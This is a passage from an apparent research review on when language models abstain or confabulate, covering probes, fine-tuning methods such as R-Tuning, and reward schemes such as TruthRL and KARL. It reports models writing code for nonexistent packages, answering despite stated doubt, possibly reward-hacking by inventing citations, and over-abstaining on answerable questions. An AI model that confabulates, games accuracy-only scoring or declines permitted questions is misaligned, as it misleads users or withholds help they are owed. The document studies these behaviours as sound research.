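where $A$ is accuracy on the answerable questions, $R$ is the rate of abstention on the unanswerable ones and $F$ is the rate of abstention on the answerable ones. A model that always abstains scores 0, as does one that never abstains. The best score was 0.292, from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which answered 63% of the answerable questions correctly and abstained on 49% of the unanswerable ones. GPT-5 Mini abstained on only 3% of the unanswerable questions.

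The models could do better when told that abstaining was an option. When instructed to say "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient, Gemini 3.1 Pro abstained on 83% of unanswerable questions, up from 30%. Its abstention rate on answerable questions rose only from 1.5% to 4.2%, so the increase was largely specific to unanswerable questions.

Pramono and colleagues also found a signal of unanswerability inside the open model Qwen3-VL-8B. They trained a probe on pairs in which a wall hid the outcome, then tested it on pairs of questions about the same video, one of which had a false premise. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.91, and it could not have done so by detecting a wall, because the video was identical within each test pair. But this was the best of twelve such tests, and the worst scored 0.57. The researchers also chose the best layer for each test after seeing the results, which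 inflates the scores. The average scores barely changed when they limited the unanswerable questions to those the model had tried to answer.

Steering Qwen3-VL-8B with this kind of signal raised abstention on answerable questions only from 0% to 1% under the ordinary prompt. Under the prompt that allowed "I don't know", the same steering raised it from 11% to 54%, so something other than a missing signal must have been preventing abstention under the ordinary prompt. In LLaVA-Video-7B, however, steering raised abstention from 13% to 50% even under the ordinary prompt.

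The typical model detected that a question was unanswerable about four times as often when the problem was in the text as when it was in the video. A question about the weight of a colour is plainly absurd, but a model has to work through the physics to determine that it can't predict where a ball will land. Extra reasoning did not always help. On one set of false-premise questions, the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL abstained 72% of the time, compared with 82% for the version without reasoning. In 24% of the reasoning version's confabulations that the researchers examined, it expressed doubt but answered anyway.

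### Requests for impossible code

*Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) tested 17 open-weight models on 270 programming requests that were impossible to satisfy. Some named a software package that does not exist, and others asked for an algorithm that would violate a theorem. The models wrote code with no basis in any real package or valid method in 54% of their responses and declined in 31%. The rest were sound in other ways, such as correcting a misspelled name. The models were not overly cautious on 91 similar but solvable tasks, where they wrongly declined only once in 1,547 responses.

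The models made up code for 94% of requests that named a non-existent package for npm, the main JavaScript registry, even though the name was the only thing they had to check. They did so for only 14% of requests with a misspelled real name. Invented names such as "express-fastrouter" combine familiar parts plausibly, so they may not trigger a signal for unfamiliar names. The models may instead have detected that the names were unfamiliar and written the code anyway. Dasu and colleagues did not examine activations, so their results can't rule this out. For impossible algorithms and contradictory requirements, the rate of baseless code fell from 84% in the group of smallest models to 32% in the group of largest models. For invented packages and features, it fell only from 88% to 61%.

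In 19% of the responses with baseless code, the model included a warning that the package might not exist or that the task might be impossible, then wrote the code. Another 66% contained no warning. These shares are approximate, because the AI judge that classified the responses agreed with human labels on only 67% of a sample. Warnings accompanied 29% of the baseless code from the three models that wrote it least often, compared with 4% for the two oldest models. Dasu and colleagues suggest that models learn to detect a problem before they learn to act on it. This would be another case of an internal signal that doesn't stop the model from answering, though here the signal also appears in the reply.

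The wording of the request also affected the outcome. The models wrote baseless code for 64% of requests presented as examples for internal documentation, but for 43% of those from someone learning a language. The tasks differed between the two settings, but documentation requests still had the higher rate after the researchers adjusted for the type of task. Whether a package exists does not depend on who is asking, so the models' decisions must have depended partly on the kind of reply that seemed expected.

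### When a model has to try first

Abstaining takes little extra computation when an unfamiliar name is enough to justify it, because the signal is available before the reply begins. It takes more when the model has to attempt an answer and then judge the attempt. MiniMax-M3, a reasoning model, wrote baseless code less often than any other model in Dasu and colleagues' tests. But on 28 of 361 prompts, it used all 16,384 tokens it was allowed without answering, and 17 of those prompts involved theoretical impossibilities. It still didn't answer five of the 28 when the researchers raised the limit to 131,072 tokens.

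A model's attempt to answer a question can contain information that the question does not. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studied a model that passes its activations through the same layers repeatedly. After 48 tokens of reasoning, before the model had stated an answer, a probe predicted whether the answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.76. A classifier that used only the words of the prompt and those 48 tokens reached 0.64. The test included only 45 wrong answers. A fine-tuned language model that read the same text did about as well as the probe, so some of the evidence was in the reasoning the model had already written.

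Having the model attempt an answer adds less when its familiarity with a name mostly determines whether it will answer correctly. Brzezinka compared the familiarity probe with a method that samples five answers and checks whether they agree. For questions about who or what a name referred to, the probe predicted Bielik-11B's wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.76 and the sampling method with 0.81, a difference within the noise. The probe needs only one pass through the model and no generated answer.

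Someone who thinks abstaining is the computationally simple default could reply that a gate can be useful without being precise. Lugoloobi and colleagues used imperfect estimates to choose which of several models should attempt each maths problem, and matched the best model's accuracy at up to 70% lower cost. The results from Cheang and colleagues allow a similar calculation for abstention, if we suppose that Llama, after learning to decline unassociated questions, abstained at the measured rates across all 12,293 statements.

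| Outcome | Always answering | With the learned gate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 3,506 | 2,472 |
| Unassociated errors | 7,381 | 1,329 |
| Associated errors | 1,406 | 1,012 |
| Abstentions | 0 | 7,480 |

The gate would prevent 73% of the errors and withhold 29.5% of the correct answers, raising the share of the model's answers that are correct from 29% to 51%. It would be worthwhile whenever the harm from an error exceeds about 16% of the benefit of a correct answer. The reply is therefore right that a coarse gate can help a great deal, at least on questions like these, where most errors occur because the model has little to recall. But associated errors, which the model's internal signals barely distinguish from correct answers, would make up 43% of the remaining errors, up from 16%.

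## What fine-tuning must add to a pretrained model

If a model registers that a name is unfamiliar but answers anyway, fine-tuning has to connect that signal to a reply such as "I don't know". The number of examples this takes, and how well the behavior generalizes to new kinds of questions, should help decide between the default and learned-capability accounts.

### Whether base models abstain

Base models rarely decline to answer, even when allowed to. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) gave three LLaMA-type base models, with 3 to 13 billion parameters, unanswerable questions, such as ones that rest on a false premise or mention an invented concept. The prompt allowed the models to refuse, and they did so for 2 to 28% of the questions, depending on the model and the question set.

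A base model has not learned to follow instructions, so it may have ignored the permission. Worked examples are a more natural way to show it what to do. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the base version of Google's PaLM 2-S by putting four answered questions before each new one. When asked where Benedict is located, the model named Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington or Texas, depending on the examples and on chance, but the correct answer was Hubbard County.

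All four examples contained answers, so the model had no abstention to imitate. It would probably abstain more often if some of the examples included abstentions, because a base model continues the patterns in its prompt. It is harder to predict whether it would abstain on the right questions. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) instead instructs base models to write "I don't know" when a question is unanswerable. Success with this prompt would show that a base model can follow the instruction, but not that it abstains by default.

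### A fallback with taught content

What a fine-tuned model does with an unfamiliar question depends on how its trainers labelled other unfamiliar questions. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, reasoned that a familiar question is easy to learn from, because pretraining has already linked it to its answer. An unfamiliar question has no such link. The model can still reduce its training loss, though, by predicting whatever responses unfamiliar questions tend to have. The best "blind guess" of this kind ignores the question altogether:

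$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{(x_i,\,s_i)\,\in\,D_{\text{unf}}} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i)$$

Here $D_{\text{unf}}$ is the set of unfamiliar training examples, $s_i$ is the response paired with question $x_i$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss. The formula resembles the one for the constant output that image classifiers drift towards, except that it sums over only the unfamiliar fine-tuning examples.

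Suppose a training set has 100 questions about where athletes were born, and the base model knows 60 of the athletes. In one version, every question is labeled with its true answer, and the 40 unfamiliar athletes were born in the United States (20), Brazil (12) and Kenya (8). A second version changes only the labels for those 40 athletes, to "I don't know". The table shows what the theory predicts for new athletes.

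| Labels on the 40 unfamiliar athletes | New familiar athlete | New unfamiliar athlete |
|---|---|---|
| True countries | Correct country | United States 50%, Brazil 30%, Kenya 20% |
| "I don't know" | Correct country | "I don't know" |

For an unfamiliar athlete from Norway, one model would give a wrong country and the other would answer "I don't know", although their training sets differ in only 40 labels. Which athletes get those labels matters as well as how many labels there are. If the trainers assigned 40 "I don't know" labels at random, about 24 would go to familiar athletes and 16 to unfamiliar ones. The model would then learn to abstain about 40% of the time, whether or not the athlete was familiar.

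Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on trivia questions with three different sets of labels. They counted a question as unfamiliar if the base model got more than half of 12 sampled answers wrong. When every label was the true answer, the fine-tuned model gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. When the unfamiliar questions were labeled "I don't know", it gave that reply more often instead. When the same number of "I don't know" labels were assigned at random, its replies did not vary with familiarity.

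They found the same pattern with multiple-choice questions, where the fallback had nothing to do with abstaining. When the correct answers to the unfamiliar training questions were always B or C, the model's predictions for unfamiliar test questions approached 50% B and 50% C. The pattern also appeared when they used reinforcement learning and changed only the reward for abstaining.

The model therefore does have a fallback response, but training determines its content. This counts against the idea that a language model with nothing to recall will abstain without being trained to. It supports the mixed account, because the model could limit "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions only by using some signal that distinguished them. The change also needed few parameters, since Kang and colleagues froze the original weights and trained small rank-16 matrices alongside them.

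The experiments don't show whether the resulting model resembles network A or network B, since both abstain on unfamiliar questions. They also provide little evidence about transfer, because each model's test questions came from the same collection as its training examples. Kang and colleagues note that their theory covers wholly unfamiliar questions, whereas many real questions are partly familiar.

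### Fine-tuning on facts new to the model

Developers often fine-tune on answers written by people or other models, and some of those answers contain facts that the model never learned. By the reasoning above, training on such answers teaches the model to confabulate. Gekhman and colleagues tested whether it also impairs the model's use of facts it learned in pretraining.

They classified each question by asking the base model 170 times, using ten different sets of examples. If it never gave the right answer, they called the fact unknown, which was the case for 36% of the questions. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. It learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones, and at first they did little harm. As it eventually learned them, its accuracy on other questions fell. A simple equation described the results well ($R^2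 = 0.86$):

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

Here $|D|$ is the size of the training set, and the two $N$s count the known and unknown examples that the model has learned to reproduce. For a set that is half known and half unknown, the equation gives an accuracy of 40.6% once the model has learned only the known half, and 36.4% after it has learned the unknown half too. The harm extended to kinds of question that were absent from the training set, so learning where one place is located could cause an error about who founded a company.

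Many of these errors concerned facts the model had known. Gekhman and colleagues trained a model only on facts it didn't know. Its accuracy on questions the base model had always answered correctly fell from 95.6% at the best point in training to 55.8% after 50 passes through the data.

The choice of known facts also affected accuracy. On facts that the base model recalled only sometimes, accuracy was 60.1% after training on facts it always recalled and 69.9% after training on facts it sometimes recalled. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning teaches a model more than style or format, even though most of its knowledge comes from pretraining.

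They also replaced the answers in a training set with "I don't know" for the half of the questions that the model didn't know. After fine-tuning, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions, and 61.8% of those answers were correct. The table gives these figures as shares of all the test questions.

| Outcome | Trained on true answers throughout | Unknown half relabelled |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 43.0% | 36.3% |
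| Wrong | 57.0% | 22.4% |
| "I don't know" | 0% | 41.3% |

Relabelling removed about five errors for every correct answer lost. It also prevented the damage from long training, since accuracy on the answered questions was still 61.8% after 50 passes. The relabelled examples gave the model a way to respond to missing knowledge without memorising anything.

*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Dang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) later found that the harm from training on new facts depends less on their overall share of the training set, which Gekhman and colleagues had varied, than on whether they are the only examples of their kind. Its experiments, mainly on Qwen2.5-1.5B, used invented people with a birth year, death year, university and field of study, to control exactly which facts a model had seen. When every training example about one attribute, such as the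 university, was new, accuracy on known facts of that kind fell by more than half. Even a few new facts did more harm in this case than when the training set also included known facts of the same kind.

Dang and colleagues also found that learning new facts weakened the model's attention to the person's name, and that larger declines in attention went with more errors. Adding a small number of known facts late in training restored the attention and much of the accuracy. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature in Gemma 2 also weakened attention to the name. If weaker attention causes the errors, training on new facts teaches a model to answer from the wording of the question without retrieving facts about the person. That would be a different fault from the wrong fallback, and a few "I don't know" labels might not fix it.

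### Training on the model's own gaps

Trainers should find out what a model knows before deciding what to teach it. In R-Tuning, the base model answers every training question once. If its answer matches the correct one, the trainers add "I am sure" after the correct answer, and otherwise they add "I am unsure". A variant replaces the answer with an expression of uncertainty. The version that adds a phrase leaves unknown facts in the training data. The results of Gekhman and colleagues suggest this would be harmful in a long training run, but Zhang and colleagues made only one pass through the data when training with R-Tuning.

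A single attempt is a crude test of knowledge, because a model that guesses on a four-option question is right a quarter of the time, and R-Tuning then trains it to say it is sure. Zhang and colleagues also tried a version that sorts the questions without using correct answers. The model answers each question ten times, and the half of the questions with the least consistent answers get the "unsure" label. This worked about as well as the original method, so a model's inconsistency is a usable guide to what it doesn't know. This version would miss questions to which the model gives the same wrong answer every time.

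Meta's procedure for Llama 3, described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), targets those cases. The developers take a passage from the pretraining data and have Llama 3 write a factual question about it. Llama 3 then answers the question several times without the passage, and scores each answer for informativeness and for correctness against the passage. When the answers are consistently informative but wrong, Llama 3 writes a refusal, which becomes the training response. The developers' stated aim is for the model to "know what it knows" rather than to add facts.

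Kazei found no equivalent stage in the published reports on Qwen3 and Gemma. This difference may help explain why Llama 3.2 3B abstains on obscure trivia and Qwen3-1.7B does not.

R-Tuning had a large effect on how often models refused the unanswerable questions that base models had mostly tried to answer. The table gives the range of refusal rates across the three models.

| Unanswerable questions | Base model, told it may refuse | Ordinary fine-tuning, told it may refuse | R-Tuning |
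|---|---|---|---|
| False premises (FalseQA) | 9–24% | 2–18% | 87–97% |
| Invented concepts (NEC) | 2–7% | 1–21% | 96–99% |
| No known or definite answer (SelfAware) | 17–28% | 5–35% | 91–97% |

Zhang and colleagues call refusal a "meta-skill" that carries over between tasks. The transfer looks broad because the training questions all had answers and the questions in the three test sets had none. But a model that refused everything would score 100% on those test sets.

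R-Tuning made models much more likely to express doubt, but its other results suggest a smaller gain in identifying which answers to doubt. The measure was average precision, which is high when a model's correct answers have higher confidence than its wrong ones. On factual questions from the same subjects as the training data, R-Tuning scored 93.2 to 94.4 and ordinary fine-tuning 92.9 to 94.0. On new subjects, R-Tuning raised the score of the 13-billion-parameter model from 64.1 to 77.3 but lowered that of the 7-billion-parameter model from 78.1 to 74.6.

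### Over-abstention

The usual side effect of this training is over-abstention, in which a model declines questions it could have answered. *DeclineCraft* (2026) used 1,000 questions with retrieved documents to test three models that their developers had fine-tuned to abstain. All three abstained correctly more often than the models they started from, but attempted fewer of the answerable questions. The study concludes that fine-tuning moves models along this trade-off without improving it. One of the three, Abstain-R1 3B, scored lower overall than its starting model, at 44.9% against 49.1%.

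The comparison is somewhat unfair to two of the models, which were trained to abstain whenever the documents lacked the answer, because *DeclineCraft* also accepts answers from the model's own knowledge. It still illustrates how over-abstention arises. A model learns a rule that fitted its training examples, such as "decline if the documents don't say", and applies it where someone else would want an answer. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models covered by Meta's report, declined most of the answerable MuSiQue questions in tests by Nguyen and colleagues, although nobody has shown that the factuality training was the cause.

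Abstention also transfers to other kinds of question less reliably than R-Tuning's results suggest. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), summarising earlier research, reports that abstention taught through instruction tuning generalises poorly across subjects and models, and that further fine-tuning can erode it. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that current models detected nearly all of the unanswerable questions in the BIG-Bench Known Unknowns dataset but almost none in the MediQ dataset. Larger models were no better. On questions about events after the training data ended, more accurate models were worse at abstaining. The learned-capability account predicts this unevenness, and the mixed account fits it if pretraining supplies a usable signal for only some of these questions.

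### Abstention from one example

*AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, November 2026) points the other way. Li and Gu changed when a reasoning model abstains by training it on a single question. The question says that the price of a payphone call drops to $0.20 a minute after 16 minutes and asks what a 36-minute call would cost, but it doesn't give the price of the first 16 minutes.

The experiments used Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, which write out their reasoning before they answer. These models often point out in their reasoning that a problem lacks a necessary quantity, then assume a value for it. In one case, Qwen3-4B wrote that a question about the cost of physical therapy did not give the number or length of the sessions. It then wrote that the answer was probably supposed to be a number, assumed one hour a week and answered $750.

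An instruction to abstain if a question is unanswerable already reduces this behaviour. Li and Gu's method makes the effect permanent. A frozen copy of the model, the teacher, has the instruction in its prompt, and the copy under training, the student, does not. The student writes a reply $y$ of $T$ tokens to the question $x$, and training brings its predictions at each token closer to the teacher's by reducing

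$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\big\|\,\pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid c, x, y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the student, $\pi_{\theta_0}$ is the teacher, $c$ is the instruction and $y_{<t}$ is the reply so far. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when the two give every possible next token the same probability, and grows as they diverge. The largest corrections come where the student starts to invent a price and the teacher would stop. Nobody has to label the question as unanswerable.

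Training took ten steps, each using 32 replies to the payphone question, so "one example" means one question with 320 replies. The student was corrected at every token using the teacher's predictions. Since Qwen3-4B typically wrote about 4,500 tokens on unanswerable questions before training, the student may have received hundreds of thousands of corrections.

Li and Gu tested the models without the instruction on 340 answerable and 404 unanswerable questions about mathematics, history and graduate-level science. The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B.

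| Version of Qwen3-4B | Answerable: correct | Answerable: declined | Unanswerable: declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90.6% | 0.0% | 47.0% |
| Before training, with the instruction | 90.3% | 0.6% | 74.8% |
| Trained on 1,120 mixed questions | 90.0% | 0.9% | 76.7% |
| Trained on 672 unanswerable questions | 89.1% | 1.2% | 83.4% |
| Trained on the payphone question | 87.1% | 3.2% | 86.1% |

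The payphone training led to about 158 more correct abstentions and 12 fewer correct answers. Qwen3-8B improved similarly, declining 85.9% of unanswerable questions, up from 47.8%, while its accuracy on answerable ones fell from 92.1 to 89.1%. Qwen3-1.7B's rate of correct abstention rose only from 53.5 to 64.1%, less than the instruction alone achieved. On the science questions, which had little in common with the training questions, Qwen3-4B declined 72.5% of the unanswerable ones, nearly three times its original rate. Li and Gu warn that longer training makes the models decline more of the hard science questions that do have answers.

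Control experiments show that the missing price matters. When Li and Gu restored the omitted sentence and trained on the complete problem, Qwen3-4B declined 45.8% of unanswerable questions, no more than before. Training on five short questions without any mathematics, such as one about an unnamed option selected under an unstated rule, raised the rate to 76.7% on average. However, training on a solvable problem about picking apples also raised it to 60.9%, so some of the effect can occur without a missing premise. The choice of question also matters, since two unanswerable puzzles on which the student and teacher hardly disagreed produced almost no change.

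### Latent capability or shifted threshold

Ten small updates are unlikely to have taught Qwen3-4B to recognise missing premises in history and physics. Li and Gu found that a probe on the original model's activations already distinguished solvable from unanswerable problems with an average AUROC of 0.957, and the same probe scored 0.955 after training. In 316 of the 404 unanswerable cases, the original model's written reasoning identified what was missing, yet it gave an unsupported answer in 135 of them (42.7%). After training, the model identified the problem in 356 cases and gave an unsupported answer in 16 of them (4.5%). Training therefore improved stated recognition a little, but its main effect was to reduce unsupported answers when the model had already identified the problem.

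The update was also simple. In a typical weight matrix, a single direction accounted for about 64% of the squared size of the initial gradient, which determines the first change training makes to the weights. It was nearly perpendicular to the gradient for training the model to refuse harmful requests. But the update changed all 252 matrices that Li and Gu examined, so it was not confined to one component of the model.

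*AbstentionOPSD* describes this as unlocking a latent capability. A sceptic could say that the training only lowered the threshold for abstaining. Both descriptions can be true, because lowering a threshold helps only if the model already scores unanswerable questions higher than answerable ones. Suppose that it abstains when such a score passes a threshold, and that the scores of the two groups follow normal curves of equal width. The distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations, is then

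$$d = z(H) - z(F)$$

where $H$ is the share of unanswerable questions the model declines, $F$ is the share of answerable ones it declines, and $z$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve. Moving the threshold changes $H$ and $F$ but leaves $d$ the same. Better discrimination raises $d$.

For Qwen3-4B, $d$ is about 2.9 before training, if we count its zero mistaken abstentions as half of one. It is 3.2 with the instruction, 3.2 after training on 672 unanswerable questions, and 2.9 after training on the payphone question alone. These differences are too small to interpret because they depend on counts of only 0 to 11 mistaken abstentions. By this rough measure, training on the payphone question moved the threshold but did not improve discrimination. A $d$ of 2.9 is already large, so the model could discriminate well before training.

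The same measure gives different results for other gaps in knowledge. When Cheang and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B to decline questions on which it had little to recall, its abstention rates give a $d$ of about 1.5 for those questions, but about zero for errors that came from a misleading association. Moving the threshold therefore could not have separated those errors from correct answers.

To tell the two explanations apart more reliably, researchers would need the model's probability of abstaining on each question before and after fine-tuning, not just its final decisions. They could then compare how many unanswerable questions each version declines when both decline the same share of answerable ones. If the two versions match at every such share, fine-tuning has only moved the threshold for abstaining. If the fine-tuned version declines more unanswerable questions, it has become better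 at distinguishing the two kinds of question. A probe fitted to the model's activations before fine-tuning would show whether they already contained the information needed to distinguish them.

The comparison should also include facts that the model never learned. Li and Gu tested only questions with something missing or inconsistent in the text, and they acknowledge that their method may fail if neither the model's activations nor the teacher shows any uncertainty about a fact. The method also requires a model that already responds to an instruction to abstain, which many base models may not do. Brzezinka's invented names would make a good test, because Qwen3 distinguishes them from real ones but never declined to answer. If a Qwen3 model trained on the payphone question began to decline questions about the invented names while still answering questions about real people it knows, one threshold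 would appear to govern both kinds of abstention. If it kept inventing biographies, it would need separate training to abstain on facts it never learned.

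## How rewards for guessing weaken abstention, and what restores it

Ten training steps on the payphone question made Qwen3-4B abstain more. Much of the reinforcement learning that developers use has the opposite effect, because it rewards correct answers and gives no credit for admitting ignorance. Abstention should survive such training if it is a simple default, and fade if it is a learned capability. The mixed account predicts that abstention will fade but the internal signal will remain intact.

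### Why guessing pays

The calibration argument in the 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues covers only base models, so it does not explain why confabulation persists after later training. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) attributes this persistence largely to how developers score models.

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model's best guess has a probability $p$ of being right, guessing earns $p$ points on average and abstaining earns none, so guessing has the higher expected score whenever $p$ is above zero.

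A penalty for errors, like the one in Jiang's scoring rule, changes this. If a wrong answer costs $L$ points, a guess earns on average

$$p - (1 - p)L$$

which is positive only when $p$ exceeds $L/(1 + L)$. To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence $t$, the test should set $L = t/(1 - t)$. For $t = 0.75$, the penalty is $0.75/0.25 = 3$ points. A model that is 80% sure then expects $0.8 - 0.2 \times 3 = 0.2$ points and should answer, while one that is 70% sure expects $0.7 - 0.3 \times 3 = -0.2$ points and should abstain. Giving 0.75 points for an abstention and nothing for an error creates the same incentive.

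Most tests have no such penalty. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that only one, WildBench, gave even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty. Its rubric could still score an "I don't know" below a reply with factual errors.

Results from two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, illustrate how scoring by accuracy alone rewards guessing. The older o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on the other 63.2%. By accuracy alone, o4-mini is the better model, even though it made nearly four times as many errors.

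Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the prompt. When they told GPT-5-mini to make its best guess if unsure, it abstained on only 1.5% of questions. Its accuracy rose to 21.8% and its error rate to 76.7%. If its original answers stayed the same, only about 9% of the additional answers were correct, compared with 43% of the original ones, so it had abstained mostly on questions it would have gotten wrong.

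The argument about tests is simple arithmetic, but the step from tests to training is less certain. Kalai and colleagues reason that developers choose data, architectures and algorithms by benchmark scores, and so in effect optimise models for guessing. They did not test this by training models under different scoring rules.

### What reinforcement learning does to abstention

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a common way to improve reasoning, resembles a test with no penalty for wrong answers. A program checks each final answer and rewards only the correct ones. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models this way on competition mathematics. Every problem came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. Since every problem had an answer, that reply never earned a reward.

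Shi and colleagues then tested the models on unanswerable word problems, factual questions and competition problems. On the word problems, the refusal rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 30% to 8%. After training, the rate was 2% or less in nine of the twelve combinations of model and question set. They call this loss a "hallucination tax". But the models refused few unanswerable questions even before training, at most about 20% on average. The experiment therefore shows that a weak tendency to abstain can fade, but it doesn't show that a strong default would.

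*AbstentionBench* compared the post-training stages of Tülu 3, a series of open models whose developers released a version after each stage. Fine-tuning on example answers and then on human preferences improved abstention on most kinds of question. The main exception was problems that omit a necessary detail, where fine-tuning on example answers made abstention much worse. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards then reduced abstention overall.

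The benchmark's best-known result comes from comparing two reasoning models with the instruction-tuned models they were built from. DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B was compared with Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, and s1.1 32B with Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct. On questions that called for abstention, the reasoning models abstained 24% less often on average. They also abstained less in mathematics and science, the subjects that reasoning training emphasises. This is only indirect evidence about rewards, because the developers made both reasoning models by fine-tuning on reasoning that other models had written. The two models may have learned from those examples that reasoning always ends in an answer.

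Raising the limit on s1.1's reasoning from 512 to 4,096 tokens improved its accuracy, but its abstention stayed flat on one set of mathematics problems and declined on another. The reasoning models often expressed doubt while reasoning but then gave a definite answer. A system prompt describing when to abstain raised abstention in both reasoning and ordinary models, with little increase in mistaken abstentions.

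### Attempts to connect reward and confabulation

Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, argues that three separate findings all point to the lack of calibrated abstention. The first, which Ravikumar attributes to Yin and colleagues (2026), is that reinforcement learning for reasoning made models more likely to call software tools that were not available, even when the training consisted of school mathematics problems and involved no tools. This fits the results of Shi and colleagues, where training on problems that always have answers also made models less likely to abstain on other tasks.

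In the second finding, an automated process told models to revise sensitive passages. GPT-5 rewrote them at greater length, while smaller models cut 50 to 73% of the text. Ravikumar acknowledges that this problem comes from a policy rather than missing knowledge, so it is not evidence about the kind of abstention discussed here.

The third is a theorem by Bastounis and colleagues (2024) about idealised systems that answer every rewording of a question consistently. Any such system that always answers must hallucinate infinitely often on some classes of problem, including one within basic arithmetic, unless it implicitly computes when to say "I don't know". Ravikumar does not claim that current language models are consistent in this sense, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly.

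Ravikumar would abandon the argument if some method that involved no abstention fixed the tool errors, the cut passages and the decline that *AbstentionBench* measured. This is a weak test because the three failures have different causes, so a single method would probably not fix them all, whether or not abstention is the common remedy. Training rewards, model release choices and product decisions are separate influences. Changing how a benchmark scores abstention affects the training reward only if developers also train on that benchmark.

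In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tested whether post-training teaches models to invent sources because invented sources look like good support. The study, which Naboulsi presents as an experimental complement to the 2025 preprint, used 900 questions about law, science and medicine. A third had well-known sources, a third had obscure but real ones, and a third had no correct source. A model that invents sources only because it can't recall real ones should invent them about equally often for questions with obscure sources and questions with none.

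Across twelve open models, the fabrication rate rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after it. An explicit request for citations raised the rate by 47.8 percentage points more in post-trained models than in base models. Before collecting the data, Naboulsi had predicted that the increase from post-training would be concentrated where the incentive to fabricate was strongest, but it was not. Adding three more models did not change that result. Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is possible but not proven, because models that had only learned to follow instructions would also produce more citations when asked. Proof would require changing the reward during training.

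### Rewards that separate abstaining from being wrong

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) made that kind of change for abstention on factual questions. It trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B with two rewards. The binary reward gave +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. The ternary reward was the same except that it gave 0 for an abstention.

Their training algorithm, GRPO, samples several replies to each question and compares each reply's reward with the group's average:

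$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for reply $i$. Training makes a reply more likely if $\hat{A}_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose two of four replies are wrong and two are abstentions. Under the binary reward, all four earn −1, so the model learns nothing from the group. Under the ternary reward, $\hat{A}_i$ is +1 for the abstentions and −1 for the wrong answers.

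The binary reward makes abstention less likely when a group contains a correct answer and never makes it more likely, so we should expect abstention to disappear. The ternary reward makes abstention more likely when a group has more wrong answers than correct ones and less likely when it has more correct ones, which amounts to a threshold of $t = 0.5$.

The binary reward gives no direct signal on questions that the model always gets wrong. If the model stops abstaining on those questions too, it must be generalising from questions it sometimes gets right. A falling constant in network A would cause this even if the network's familiarity signal stayed the same.

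The ternary reward can lead a model to abstain on every question before it has learned to answer more of them, according to *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026). Early in training, many groups of replies contain only wrong answers and abstentions, and all of these groups favour abstaining. Once the model always abstains, all replies earn the same reward and learning stops. *KARL* calls this state the "abstention trap".

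The method in *KARL* rewards abstention only if none of the sampled answers to a question is correct. If at least one is correct, an abstention is penalized as much as an error. In the first stage of training, it rewards only correct answers on some questions, which lets accuracy improve before the model learns to abstain more. The table compares the methods on factual questions without supporting documents. Wei and colleagues used the CRAG benchmark, and *KARL* used Natural Questions, a set of real search queries.

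| Study and model | Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | None | 40.1% | 44.5% | 15.4% |
| | Binary reward | 42.8% | 57.2% | 0.0% |
| | Ternary reward | 38.7% | 16.3% | 45.0% |
| Wei and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | None | 30.6% | 48.1% | 21.3% |
| | Binary reward | 35.3% | 64.5% | 0.2% |
| | Ternary reward | 24.9% | 8.7% | 66.4% |
| *KARL*, Llama 3.1 8B | None | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% |
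| | Binary reward | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0.0% |
| | Ternary reward | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% |
| | KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% |

The binary reward eliminated abstention in all three cases. It did not always increase errors, because training on Natural Questions also taught Llama to answer many more of them correctly. Whether abstention reduces the number of correct answers therefore depends on the baseline. KARL gave slightly more correct answers than the untrained model. Compared with the binary reward, KARL gave 13.6 percentage points fewer correct answers and 27 points fewer errors, while the ternary reward gave 21.4 points fewer correct answers and 32.2 points fewer errors.

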